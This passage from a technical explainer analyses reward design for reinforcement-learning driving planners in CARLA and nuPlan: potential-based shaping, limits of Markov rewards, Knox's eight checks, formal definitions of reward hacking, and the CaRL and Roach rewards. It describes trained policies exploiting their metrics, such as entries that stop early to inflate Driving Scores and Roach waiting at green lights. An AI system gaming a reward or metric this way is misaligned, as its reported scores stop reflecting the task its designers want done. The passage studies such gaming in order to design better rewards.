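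Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a number for each state that says roughly how promising it is. Each move from a state s to the next state s′ then earns an additional

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. Over an episode of N steps, the discounted additions cancel in the same way as the changes in score, leaving

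γᴺΦ(final state) − Φ(first state).

If the designer sets the potential to 0 at the end of every episode, only −Φ(first state) remains. The policy doesn't affect the first state, so the addition shifts every policy's return by the same amount and preserves the whole ranking of policies.

In the chess example, the potential could be the program's lead in pieces. Captures would still earn points during the game, but the last move would subtract the accumulated lead, so only the result would count. Without discounting, the reward for changes in a driving score is likewise the end-of-drive reward plus shaping, with the score so far as the potential. However, shaping cannot correct the distortion from discounting, because it preserves the best policy of the discounted problem.

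Other additions are riskier. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the paper, describes a simulated bicycle that learned to ride in circles. This can happen when a reward for moving towards a goal has no matching deduction for moving away, because each circle then earns something. With a potential-based addition, the extra rewards over a full circle would sum to zero, apart from discounting. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further knowledge of how the environment behaves, only potential-based additions are guaranteed to preserve the best policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends their work to all reward changes that preserve the optimal policies.

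An ordinary speeding penalty is not based on a potential, since the car never gets the lost points back. On a particular benchmark, it can still leave the best policy unchanged. The Driving Score does not count speeding, so a lawful drive and a fast one can both score 100, and the penalty just breaks the tie in favor of the lawful one. But suppose a car can escape a collision from behind only by briefly exceeding the limit, and it scores 100 if it escapes and 60 if it doesn't. If the reward is the score minus a speeding penalty, escaping is still the better choice with a penalty of 2 points, but a penalty of 50 makes being hit the better one. Whether a penalty changes the best policy therefore depends on its size and on how often it conflicts with the metric.

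### Scores that belong to a whole dataset

The driving metrics average the scores of separate scenes or routes, so a reward can match them one drive at a time. Some computer vision metrics, such as Panoptic Quality (PQ), can't be matched this way. PQ measures how well a model divides pictures into labelled regions. For each class of object, it adds up the overlaps between correctly matched regions and the true ones, then divides the total by the number of matches plus half the number of false regions and half the number of missed ones.

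Suppose a model finds the single object in each of two pictures with an overlap of 0.8, but adds two false regions in the second. Scored separately, the pictures would get 0.8 and 0.8 / (1 + 1) = 0.4, an average of 0.6. PQ pools the two pictures before dividing and gives 1.6 / (2 + 1) = 0.53. How much a false region lowers PQ depends on the model's results for all the other pictures, so no picture has a fixed reward of its own.

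*Tuning computer vision models with task rewards* (Pinto, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2023) replaces PQ with a reward for each picture. The reward adds up the overlaps of the matched regions and subtracts 0.3 for every false region, which gives 0.8 and 0.2 in the example. PQ rose from 43.1 to 46.1 when they used this reward to tune a model that had learned to imitate labelled pictures.

They did something similar for mean average precision, a metric for object detection that also depends on how a model ranks its detections by confidence. Their reward counted the objects found and subtracted 0.3 for each duplicate, and the model learned its confidence values through separate supervised training. After further adjustments to the reward, mean average precision rose from 39.2 to 54.3.

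In both cases the reward and the metric rose together during training. This is evidence that the reward is a useful substitute for the metric in the range that training covered, but it doesn't prove that the two have the same optimum. Pinto and colleagues warn that a model may exploit weaknesses in a reward, and that an existing metric may differ from what users need.

A deeper problem is that a limit on an average can reverse the choice between two planners when each is combined with the same third planner. Suppose a company rejects any planner that collides in more than 2% of scenes and chooses the highest-scoring one that remains. Planner A collides in 1% of scenes and scores 80, while planner B collides in 3% and scores 90, so the company chooses A. Suppose instead that a very cautious planner, with no collisions and a score of 50, handles a random half of the scenes in each case. The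 combination with A collides in 0.5% of scenes and scores 65, while the combination with B collides in 1.5% and scores 70, so the company chooses B.

No single reward can reproduce both choices. If A had a higher average return than B, its return would still be higher after the same cautious planner replaced half of each. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that goals with such limits can violate the conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

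### What a reward without memory cannot express

A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that no such reward can express some tasks, such as to keep moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is.

A simplified version of EC, the EPDMS term that compares a model's successive plans, shows why. Suppose the model chooses a gentle or a brisk plan at each of two moments, the first choice doesn't affect what it sees at the second, and the metric asks only for consistency. Let g₁ and b₁ be the rewards for a gentle and a brisk plan at the first moment, and g₂ and b₂ those at the second. Then

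(g₁ + g₂) + (b₁ + b₂) = (g₁ + b₂) + (b₁ + g₂).

The left side adds the returns of the two consistent policies, and the right side adds those of the two inconsistent ones. If both consistent policies have the highest possible return, both inconsistent ones must have it too. Adding the previous plan to the state solves the problem, because the reward can then depend on a comparison of the previous and current plans. Another solution is to use several rewards together. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that they can characterise any set of deterministic policies, but standard PPO maximises only one return.

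Abel and colleagues also tested how common such cases are by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many settings, typically in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some sets had no Markov reward that made exactly those policies the best. This happened more often when the policies in a set differed more from one another.

The limit is less severe when the reward and the metric only need to share a best policy. A reward for gentle plans at both moments leads to a policy with the highest score, even though it excludes the equally good brisk one. In general, if a best policy chooses actions from the current state alone, a reward of 1 for each action that matches it and 0 for any other shares that best policy with the metric. But writing this reward requires already knowing the best policy.

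Matching the metric's whole ranking is harder. Bowling and colleagues identify five conditions that a goal must meet for a Markov reward to rank all distributions of histories correctly. Four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's, and a benchmark that averages scores meets them automatically. The fifth requires that adding the same opening steps to two drives multiplies the difference in their values by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on those steps.

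CARLA's Driving Score fails this condition. A clean half-route scores 50 points and one with a vehicle collision scores 30, a difference of 20. Putting the same clean first half before both raises the scores to 100 and 60, which doubles the difference to 40. But the clean half-route scores 30 points more than one that stops after covering 20% of the full distance, and putting the same first half before both leaves that difference unchanged. If the state also records the distance covered and the penalty factor so far, a reward for changes in the score can follow the metric exactly.

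*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the broader objection that a single reward cannot express goals whose parts have no common scale. nuPlan's metric already puts safety, progress and comfort on one scale, so when a reward is fitted to that metric, the objection applies to the benchmark's formula.

Abel and colleagues also proved that some tasks have a suitable Markov reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, even when the environments have the same states and actions. A proof that a reward has the same optimum as nuPlan's score in nuPlan's scenes therefore doesn't carry over to CARLA.

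## Checking a reward on policies that fall short of the best

A proof that a reward and a metric share an optimum applies only to the best possible driving. If a faultless drive earns 100 under both formulas and nothing else does, a designer could shuffle the returns of all other policies without changing the optimum. But every policy that researchers train falls short of that optimum. On CARLA's longest6 v2 benchmark, CaRL averages a Driving Score of 64, and the best planner that Jaeger and colleagues tested there, the rule-based PDM-Lite, reaches 73.

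Suppose car A hits another vehicle after 10% of a CARLA route but drives on to the end, while car B drives faultlessly for 40% of the route and then stops for good. Under version 2.0 of the Driving Score, A gets 100 × 0.60 = 60 and B gets 40. CaRL's general-purpose reward gives one point for each percent of the route covered, and a collision subtracts one point and ends the episode, so A's return is 10 − 1 = 9. The episode also ends if a car stands still for 90 seconds, but with no deduction, so B's return is 40. Ignoring discounting, A is 20 points ahead of B on the Driving Score but 31 points behind on the reward.

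The opposite reversal can happen near the end of a route:

| Car | Driving Score (2.0) | CaRL's return |
|---|---|---|
| A: hits a vehicle at 10%, then finishes | 60 | 9 |
| B: stops cleanly at 40% | 40 | 40 |
| C: hits a vehicle at 99%, then finishes | 60 | 98 |
| D: stops cleanly at 97% | 97 | 97 |

A and C have the same Driving Score because the metric doesn't account for where on the route a collision happens. That location almost entirely determines the return. C comes within two points of the maximum return but falls 40 points short of the maximum score, so a nearly perfect return doesn't guarantee a high score.

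These reversals aren't necessarily faults in the reward. Many people would rather sit in car B than in car A, which agrees with the reward's ranking. In the other pair, they would probably agree with the metric's ranking. One practical drawback of how the reward treats A is that the policy gets no practice at driving on after a crash, even though the benchmark gives points for doing so.

### Stopping early to score higher

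The metric can also favour strange behaviour by itself. An example is the planner that handles each of 90 hazards with a probability of 84%, for which Jaeger and colleagues simulated an average Driving Score of 0.6. A short calculation gives the same result. At each hazard, the penalty factor either stays the same or, with a probability of 16%, shrinks to 0.65 of its value. Each hazard therefore multiplies the expected factor by

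0.84 + 0.16 × 0.65 = 0.944.

Over 90 hazards this leaves 0.944⁹⁰ = 0.0056, or 0.56 points out of 100. If the car instead stops for good after n hazards, its expected score is

100 × (n/90) × 0.944ⁿ.

| Hazards before stopping | 5 | 10 | 17 | 30 | 60 | 90 (finishes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Driving Score | 4.2 | 6.2 | 7.1 | 5.9 | 2.1 | 0.6 |

The planner scores about twelve times as much if it stops after 17 hazards, less than a fifth of the way. The calculation assumes that the hazards are evenly spaced, that failing one doesn't affect the next, that every failure multiplies the score by the same factor and that the car commits no other infractions. It also assumes that stopping isn't penalized. This is realistic as long as the car doesn't stop inside a staged hazard, because CARLA deducts nothing when it ends the drive of an inactive car.

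Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, described this flaw and used it in CARLA's 2024 contest. If a route is L kilometres long and infractions multiply a car's score by a factor I per kilometre, a car that stops after a fraction x of the route can expect a score of about

100 · x · I^(xL).

This is highest at x = −1/(L ln I). Stopping early raises the score whenever the penalty factor for the full route would fall below 1/e, or about 0.37. Two collisions with vehicles would bring the factor down to 0.60² = 0.36.

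Their model, TransFuser++, had learned to drive by imitation, using camera and lidar data. On validation routes averaging 10.3 km, they estimated I at 0.43, which puts the best stopping point at 1.18 km. Because this was a rough estimate, they made the car stop after 1.5 km. Its average Driving Score rose from 0.96 to 5.10, although its driving had not improved and the share of the route it completed fell from 69% to 11%. The model came first in one track of the contest and second in the other.

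No good entry completed more than 18.1% of the distance on the contest's hidden test routes. Zimmerlin and colleagues conclude that all the good entries stopped early, whether or not their designers intended it. Low completion alone doesn't show whether a car gave up on purpose or got stuck, but CARLA confirmed that participants were looking for the best moment to stop.

The incentive to stop early depends heavily on route length. On the much shorter routes of longest6 v2, CaRL completes 82% of the distance. Its score of 64 suggests an average penalty factor of roughly 0.78, far above the level at which stopping early would raise the score.

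Zimmerlin and colleagues proposed replacing the penalty factor for the whole drive with the factor per kilometre. The score becomes 100 · x · I, which always rises with distance. Because this formula raises scores, they recalculated their results with harsher penalties to keep the numbers in a similar range, multiplying every penalty factor by 0.2 (from 0.5 to 0.1 for hitting a pedestrian, for example). TransFuser++ now scored higher if it kept driving (4.94) than if it stopped early (2.27), the reverse of the original order.

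CARLA's own remedy was the additive penalty formula of version 2.1. In the example with 90 hazards, a coefficient of 0.54 penalizes a first infraction as much as the old factor of 0.65 did. The planner can then expect about 12 points for finishing and 9 for stopping after 17 hazards, so choosing a stopping point in advance no longer helps.

A car that keeps track of its own infractions can still gain by stopping early. In about 4% of drives, this planner would pass the first 18 hazards without a fault and have 20 points at that stage. If it drove to the end, it would fail about 12 of the remaining 72 hazards and finish with about 15 points on average. CARLA's change therefore removes most, but not all, of the incentive to stop early.

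A reward copied from version 2.0 would carry the same incentive into training. If each step earns the change in the score, the return equals the score. A perfect policy would still finish the route, so good driving is optimal under both the reward and the metric. But for a policy that fails 16% of hazards on a route with 90 of them, the expected loss at the next hazard exceeds the gain from the added distance once the car has covered about 19% of the route. That policy earns more by parking at that point, so training would push it toward parking.

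### Eight checks for a driving reward

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) proposed eight checks that designers can make without training anything new, or by looking at existing policies. They applied the checks to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten in detail, mostly by corresponding with the researchers.

| Check | What to look for | What Knox and colleagues found |
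|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Rewards for how to drive, such as keeping to the lane centre, with no guarantee that they preserve the best policy | 13 of 19 papers clearly used shaping; none of the eight studied in detail discussed a guarantee |
| 2. Wrong preferences | Pairs of drives that people and the reward rank in opposite orders | 7 of 9 rewards preferred a crash to staying parked |
| 3. Wrong risk tolerance | The crash rate at which driving becomes no better than staying parked | All 9 rewards accepted more crashes than a drunk teenager would cause |
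| 4. Loopholes | Bad behaviour in trained policies that the reward encourages | A racing car kept to the middle of the track and missed the best line |
| 5. Missing attributes | Outcomes that matter but have no term | Passenger comfort is a typical omission |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Terms that count the same outcome twice | A collision penalty and a repair-cost penalty would both count damage to the car |
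| 7. Trial and error | Weights adjusted until the trained policy looks right | All 8 groups that described their process worked this way |
| 8. Incomplete description | No full account of the reward, discount factor, end conditions or step length | 9 of 10 papers left something out |

A reward that fails any of checks 1 to 4 has a fault, whereas failing any of checks 5 to 8 is only a warning. Knox and colleagues found no blatant loopholes in published driving rewards, and suspected that designers had already removed them by trial and error. Jaeger and colleagues later found such a loophole in the reward of Roach, an earlier CARLA planner that sometimes learned to wait at green lights.

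For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that never leaves its parking space. They assume everyone would prefer the parked car. The benchmark metrics do badly on this check too. If the crash ends the drive, CARLA's Driving Score gives the first car 50 × 0.60 = 30 points and the parked car 0. nuPlan's closed-loop score gives both cars 0, the first for an at-fault collision and the second for making too little progress. CaRL's reward gives the first car 49 and the parked car 0.

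The third check turns this comparison into a number. Let G be the return of a drive, and let p be the probability of a successful drive at which taking the trip is exactly as good as staying parked:

G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash).

Suppose a trip is 10 km long, each percent of the route earns one point, and a collision ends the drive and subtracts C points. A successful trip then scores 100, staying parked scores 0, and a crash halfway scores 50 − C. With C = 150, the crash scores −100 and p is 0.5. At this point there is one successful 10 km trip for every crash after 5 km, or one collision every 15 km. A car that crashes less often than that would therefore score higher on average than a parked car.

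For these trips, the break-even distance per collision is C/10 kilometres whenever C is above 50. If the designer wants a car to stay parked unless it can drive 100,000 km per collision, C has to be 1,000,000, or ten thousand times the value of a successful trip. CaRL subtracts only one point for a collision, so even a car that crashes halfway through every trip scores higher than a parked one, and the reward favours driving at any crash rate.

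Under even the strictest of the nine rewards that Knox and colleagues could analyse, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk driver aged 16 or 17 and still count as acceptable. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real safety standards don't apply. The survey is also small and covers work from several years ago. But the worked example shows how easily a penalty that looks large can be too small to rule out an absurd crash rate.

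A realistic crash penalty could make learning impossible. An untrained car crashes almost every time, so if each crash deducts a million points, the quickest way to improve the score is to stop moving. Jaeger and colleagues keep their deduction small to avoid punishing the policy for starting to drive. Knox and colleagues accept that the problem exists but want to solve it separately. A designer could begin with a policy that already drives fairly well, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the policy improves. The final reward would then reflect the intended risk tolerance.

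Knox and colleagues partly support tuning a reward to a metric. They recommend that, where possible, the return without shaping be equivalent to the main metric used to judge the policy. Copying nuPlan's published weights follows this advice if nuPlan's score measures what the designer wants. Adjusting weights by trial and error is riskier, because the resulting weights may suit only the algorithm, training time and setting in which the designer tested them. Knox and colleagues make exceptions for tuning a separate shaping reward, and for correcting a reward after the designer learns from a trained policy that their idea of the task was mistaken.

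### A reward that a parked car can maximise

A reward can pass the crash test and still be useless on its own. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained policies on more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco with a reward that has only two terms. At each step, the car receives

min(d − 1, 0) + clip(−1 − e, −2, 0).

Here d is the distance in metres to the nearest vehicle, and e is the distance to the edge of the road, which is negative while the car is on the road. The first term penalises coming within a metre of another vehicle, and the second penalises coming within a metre of the road's edge or leaving the road. Neither term can be positive, so the highest possible return is 0.

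The reward correctly ranks a parked car with enough space around it, which has a return of 0, above a crash, which has a negative return. But a successful trip also earns 0 at best, so p is 1 in the equation for risk tolerance. Driving is therefore never better than parking, and it is worse if there is any risk of a crash. Under CaRL's reward, by contrast, driving is worth the risk at any crash rate.

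Lu and colleagues did not rely on the reward alone. They combined it with imitation learning. Their tests used ten-second scenes in non-reactive traffic. A failure is a scene with a collision or a departure from the road, and progress is relative to the human's distance. The figures are averages over three training runs on the full dataset:

| Training | Failures, all scenes | Failures, hardest 1% | Progress |
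|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.4% | 9.7% | 99% |
| Reward only | 6.7% | 5.3% | 78% |
| Both | 3.4% | 3.7% | 95% |

The reward nearly halved failures in the hardest scenes, but without imitation the car fell well behind the human. Jaeger and colleagues explain that the policy still has to keep moving to avoid collisions, because replayed cars cannot brake for a stationary car and will run into it. In reactive traffic, the cars behind would stop, and a policy that never moves would have the highest possible return.

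The best policy for the same reward can differ between two kinds of traffic. Lu and colleagues found that adding a small reward for progress made the combined policy cover much more distance without a major loss of safety, but adding a large one made its driving worse.

### What it would take to rule out reversals

Each of these checks looks for particular pairs of policies that a reward puts in the wrong order. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a designer can be sure that no such pair exists. Reward hacking is their term for what happens when training on an imperfect reward, the proxy, leads to poor results under the true one. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

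G₁(π) < G₁(π′) and G₂(π) > G₂(π′),

where G₁ and G₂ are the average returns under the two rewards. If no such pair exists, the two are unhackable, and improving a policy under the proxy can never make it worse under the true reward. Ties do not count as disagreements.

Their simplest example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. If the proxy gives one point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, it is unhackable. If it gives points only for the attic, it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the opposite. In this example, leaving rooms out of the proxy is harmless only if they are worth no more in total than any single room that remains.

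The robot has only eight possible policies, because it either cleans each room or doesn't. Allowing policies to act at random makes the condition much harder to meet. Suppose that a perfect car has a score and a return of 100, a parked car has 0 for both, and a car that stops partway has a score of 40 and a return of 55. The reward ranks all three correctly. Now add a policy that flips a coin before each trip to decide whether to drive perfectly or stay parked. It averages 50 on both measures, so it beats the car that stops partway on score but loses to it on return. To prevent all such reversals, the car that stops partway must have a return of exactly 40.

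Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this. If all policies are allowed, including random ones, two rewards are free of reversals only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return. This holds even among policies whose return is within a fixed margin of the best, however small the margin, so training a better policy does not remove the possibility of a reversal. But for any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, there is always a proxy that ranks them differently from the true reward, doesn't give them all the same return and still causes no reversals.

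The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. CARLA's Driving Score meets the second condition if the state includes the distance covered and past penalties. CaRL's reward ranks some policies differently from that score, so reversals such as the one between cars A and B are unavoidable. Adjusting the reward's penalties could change which policies are reversed, but couldn't remove every reversal unless the reward ranked policies exactly as the score does.

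Even if a reversal exists, training may not run into it. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict, partly because it counts policies that training would almost never find. They recommend validating a trained policy before using it, and limiting either the set of possible policies or the amount of optimisation. A designer who trains on a reward different from the metric can save versions of the policy throughout training and check whether their returns and scores rise together. Returns and scores can agree across twenty saved versions even though they can't agree across all policies, but this is weak evidence about versions produced by longer training.

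Even if the reward copies the metric exactly, the metric is still a proxy for good driving, and the theorem applies to that pair too if good driving can be written as a reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a less strict definition of reward hacking that is easier to use here. It defines reward hacking as optimising a proxy and getting a policy that does worse on the true reward than a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Suppose the true goal is to reach the destination and the base policy is a version of TransFuser++ that keeps driving. If completion and the Driving Score tend to rise together under that policy, stopping after 1.5 km is reward hacking, because it raised the score fivefold while the car covered a sixth of the distance.

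## A general-purpose reward built on route completion

CaRL's reward gives credit only for progress along the route. Every other term either reduces that credit or ends the episode. Jaeger and colleagues designed it as an alternative to the reward used by Roach, an earlier CARLA planner. Roach's reward adds up separate terms for speed, position and heading. It worked in small training runs but failed with larger mini-batches.

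### The formula term by term

At each step the policy receives

r = RC × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × … − T.

RC is the percentage of the route that the car covered in that step. Each p is a soft penalty, a factor between 0 and 1 that stays at 1 as long as the car obeys one particular rule. T is a deduction that applies only when a serious infraction ends the episode. In CARLA, the soft penalties are:

| Fault | Factor | Duration |
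|---|---|---|
| Driving on a sidewalk or in an oncoming lane | 0 | one step |
| Distance from the nearest lane centre (outside junctions) | falls from 1 at the centre to 0 at the lane marking | one step |
| Speeding | falls from 1 at the limit to 0 at 8 km/h above it | one step |
| Short time to collision | 0.5 | 500 steps |
| Discomfort | 1 − n/12 if the car exceeds n of six limits | 500 steps |

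Suppose a car covers 0.1% of its route in one step. If it is 4 km/h over the limit and halfway between the lane centre and the marking, it earns 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025 points. For the time-to-collision rule, the training code predicts where every road user will be over the next second if nobody changes speed. If the car's outline would overlap another road user's, the factor drops to 0.5 for the next 50 seconds.

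Six events end the episode: a collision, leaving the road, running a red light, running a stop sign, straying more than 30 metres from the route and standing still for 90 seconds. The penalty T is 1 for collisions and red lights and 0 for the other four. The main punishment is therefore the loss of all further progress. On a one-kilometre training route, a collision after 200 metres forfeits the 80 points still available for progress, while T deducts only one point, equivalent to ten metres of driving.

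The size of the soft penalties matters most at the start of training. An untrained policy steers, accelerates and brakes almost at random, so it breaks the comfort limits straight away. If the comfort factor then fell to 0, the policy would get no reward for the next 50 seconds whatever it did, and could not learn that driving forward is useful. Jaeger and colleagues therefore never let this factor fall below 0.5. A soft penalty also lets the policy break a minor rule in an emergency, such as by speeding up to avoid a crash.

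### Three principles and how well the reward follows them

Jaeger and colleagues give three principles for the design. The total reward is finite, because a route has only 100 points of progress to collect. The reward specifies what the car should do, not how. The best policy under the reward is also the best under the metric.

The second principle mainly excludes hand-written driving rules, such as a formula for the right speed at each moment. The lane-centre penalty is harder to reconcile with this principle, since keeping to the middle of a lane is a way of driving rather than a goal. Jaeger and colleagues included the penalty because a policy trained without it still learns to drive but does not learn to follow lanes, which looks unnatural.

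The third principle relies on the argument that a complete route without infractions earns the maximum under both formulas. The Driving Score ignores lane position and comfort, so the added penalties for them would be harmless if a car could always avoid them. But a car changing lanes outside a junction has to cross a marking, where the factor is 0. If it moves sideways at a steady rate, the factor averages 0.5, so a 30-metre lane change loses 1.5 points on a one-kilometre route. The best possible return on such a route is therefore a little below 100, and the best policy depends on the relative sizes of the penalties.

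When a car must either incur a soft penalty or collide, the reward mostly favours the right behaviour. A soft penalty can remove no more than the progress made while it lasts, whereas a collision removes all remaining progress plus one point. A car that brakes hard or swerves across a marking to avoid a collision, and then drives on, therefore gets a higher return than one that collides at the same spot.

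A larger gap comes from faults that the metric penalises but the reward omits. CARLA deducts points for driving much slower than the surrounding traffic and for failing to yield to an emergency vehicle, but CaRL's reward has no term for either. Without discounting, a car that crawled along the whole route but made no other mistakes would earn nearly the full return. Under version 2.0 of the metric, four slow-driving infractions at the highest severity would reduce its score to 100 × 0.70⁴ = 24. Discounting lowers the return for crawling, but by an amount unrelated to CARLA's rule.

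The speeding penalty can conflict with the metric. CARLA gives each new car a limit of 30 km/h until it passes its first speed sign, while the background traffic on longest6 v2 can reach 80 km/h. Before that first sign, a car that keeps up with fast traffic earns no reward for progress at 38 km/h or more, and a car that obeys the limit risks a slow-driving infraction. The reward and the metric therefore share an optimum only approximately. Jaeger and colleagues also use the weaker wording, that their reward "closely aligns" with the Driving Score.

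### Why Roach waited at green lights

Roach's reward, which Zhang, Liniger and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach*, adapted from earlier work, is a sum. Before an episode ends, each step earns

r = (1 − |v − v\*| / 6) − 0.5d − θ − a.

Here v is the car's speed in metres per second, v\* is its target speed, d is its distance in metres from the centre of the planned lane, and θ is its heading error in radians. The term a is 0.1 if the steering has changed noticeably since the last step. A collision, a red-light violation or a stop-sign violation ends the episode with a reward of −1 − v. Straying 3.5 metres from the planned lane or standing still for 90 seconds ends it with a reward of −1. When the car reaches its destination, it gets a new one, so an episode without faults never ends.

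Hand-written rules set v\*. It is 6 m/s on a clear road and falls towards 0 as the car gets close to a vehicle, a pedestrian or a red light. This causes the problem at traffic lights. While a car waits at a red light, v and v\* are both 0, so it earns the maximum of 1 point per step. When the light turns green, v\* rises to 6 and a stationary car earns 0. If the car drives off well, it can earn up to 1 point per step again. But a policy that has barely learned to drive is likely to crash if it moves, and waiting for the next red light is safe.

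Suppose that the light is green for 5 seconds and red for 30, and that a moving car always earns the full point until it crashes. With Roach's discount factor of 0.99 and ten steps a second, the choices when the light turns green have these values:

| Choice | Discounted return over 35 seconds |
|---|---|
| Drive without a fault | 97 |
| Wait for the next red light | 58 |
| Drive off and crash at 6 m/s after 5 seconds | 35 |

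A policy that would crash after 5 seconds improves its return by waiting, and once it waits, it gets little practice at starting to drive. Waiting is only a local optimum, since driving well earns a higher return. The rule against standing still for 90 seconds barely deters waiting, because discounting reduces any reward or penalty that far ahead to about 0.01% of its value.

Jaeger and colleagues saw this behaviour in a model that had trained for about two million steps. In many runs it faded with further training, though not completely. One fully trained policy slowed from 4 to 3 m/s as it approached a green light and sped up to 5 m/s after passing it, presumably because slowing down gave it a better chance of meeting the next red.

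The CaRL paper attributes the loophole to the unlimited reward that Roach can collect. But discounting already limits Roach's return. With a discount factor of 0.99, 1 point per step for ever is worth 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. The more important difference is that a stationary car earns nothing under CaRL's reward, whatever the colour of the light.

The hand-written rules also limit how well Roach can drive. Zhang and colleagues found that it slowed for cars in neighbouring lanes on multi-lane freeways, because the hazard detector had counted them as obstacles during training. It also tended to collide after right turns, where the detector's field of about 40 degrees missed vehicles and pedestrians on the right. They suggested a better detector or a reward without one. Jaeger and colleagues add that the 3.5-metre limit forces Roach to change lanes exactly where the route planner puts the change,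 so it sometimes stops on a highway to let another car pass or hits the other car.

*PlanRL* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) kept Roach's summed reward but changed what the policy outputs. The policy chooses an acceleration and a sideways offset, and a separate planner uses them to compute a smooth path. Its driving scores on two older CARLA benchmarks were 5% and 11% higher than those of the best earlier planners that control the car directly. A better design elsewhere in the system can therefore improve results even with Roach's reward, at least on those easier tests.

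### Larger mini-batches

The experiment that separates the two rewards most clearly used longest6 v2, with five training runs per setting and three evaluations of each trained policy. Jaeger and colleagues first reproduced Roach with its published PPO settings and got a Driving Score of 22 ± 14, where the second number is the standard deviation between training runs. Settings that other researchers had developed for Atari video games raised this to 33 ± 10. Using the mean of the policy's action distribution instead of its most probable value gave 34 ± 7. Only then did they exchange the reward and enlarge the mini-batches:

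| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

With small mini-batches, Roach's detailed guidance was an advantage. With larger ones, its policy got stuck standing still on many routes. The formula shows why this is tempting. On a clear road, a car that stands straight in the middle of its lane earns 0 per step. A learner that drives at 3 m/s, one metre off-centre and 0.2 radians off course, while constantly correcting its steering, earns

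0.5 − 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.1 = −0.3.

The policy would also lose 4 points if it crashed at that speed. Standing still therefore scores better than driving until the policy gets both speed and steering roughly right.

CaRL's reward gives the same learner a little for every metre it drives within its lane, however clumsily. A collision cancels the first ten metres of progress, so the learner still has some reason to stand still, but driving earns more once it gets further than that.

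It is less certain why larger mini-batches make such traps worse. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that the cause is their steadier adjustments, which are less likely than noisy ones to push a policy out of a local optimum by accident.

Fewer adjustments to the policy may also explain part of the drop. The larger mini-batch came from collecting four times as much driving per round, while the number of adjustments per round stayed at 16. Over 10 million steps, that reduced the total from about 156,000 adjustments to about 39,000. By the end of training, the policy with Roach's reward had started to accelerate but had not yet learned to steer, so it might have recovered with more time. The experiment therefore shows only that Roach's reward fails with this mini-batch size and this amount of training.

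The best results of the two rewards, 34 and 38, are also close. With five runs each, the standard error of the difference is about 3.4 points, almost as large as the difference. At this scale, CaRL's reward has no clear advantage in driving quality. Its advantage is that it still works with the large mini-batches needed to train efficiently on much more data.

### Scaling to 300 million steps

For the final CARLA model, Jaeger and colleagues trained for a week on one server with eight graphics processors. They increased the data from 10 million to 300 million steps and the mini-batch from 1,024 to 16,384. The Driving Score rose from 31 ± 7 to 64 ± 2, and route completion rose from 63% to 82%. The results for the larger setting come from three training runs. Because they increased the data and mini-batch together, we can't tell how much each contributed.

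The smaller model in this comparison scored 31, not 38, because it already had the final model's inputs. Its view reached 78 metres ahead instead of 30, which gives a fast car time to react, and it saw the planned route only inside junctions, so it had to choose its own lanes elsewhere. This made the task harder and lowered the score from 41 to 31 with 10 million steps, but Jaeger and colleagues found the wider view important for scores above 50.

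On longest6 v2, the final model compares with other planners as follows:

| Planner | Method | Driving Score | Route completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | hand-written rules | 73 | 100% |
| CaRL | reinforcement learning | 64 | 82% |
| PlanT | imitation of PDM-Lite | 62 | 96% |
| Roach | reinforcement learning | 22 | 77% |
| Think2Drive | reinforcement learning | 7 | 39% |

The reward alone doesn't explain the 42-point gap between CaRL and Roach, because CaRL also had better PPO settings, 30 times as much data, a wider view and a slightly different network. Jaeger and colleagues didn't train a policy with Roach's reward on 300 million steps with small mini-batches. That would have been slow, but it would have separated the effect of the reward from that of the amount of data. The comparison with Think2Drive, which also uses a summed reward, is even weaker because its code isn't public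 and the team had to rebuild it from a paper that leaves out several key settings.

PDM-Lite reads from the simulator which staged hazard is coming and how it will unfold, which no real car could do, and it has special rules for some hazards. It is also slower, averaging 12.5 km/h against CaRL's 16.4. CaRL loses many of its points by failing to finish routes, most often because it misses a highway exit. This happens largely because the route is hidden from CaRL outside junctions. The same policy network with Roach's original view reached 94% completion after only 10 million steps. The reward contributes less, since missing an exit forfeits the remaining progress under both the reward and the metric.

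All of this evidence comes from PPO, which learns from the sum of rewards over many steps. Jaeger and colleagues warn that such sparse guidance may be harder to use with algorithms based on Q-learning, which rely more on the reward at each step, but they did not test any of these algorithms.

### Adapting the reward to nuPlan

The reward needed several changes before it worked on nuPlan:

| | CARLA | nuPlan |
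|---|---|---|
| Events that end the episode | six | collision while moving, leaving the drivable area |
| Lane-centre factor starts to fall | at the centre | 0.5 m from the centre |
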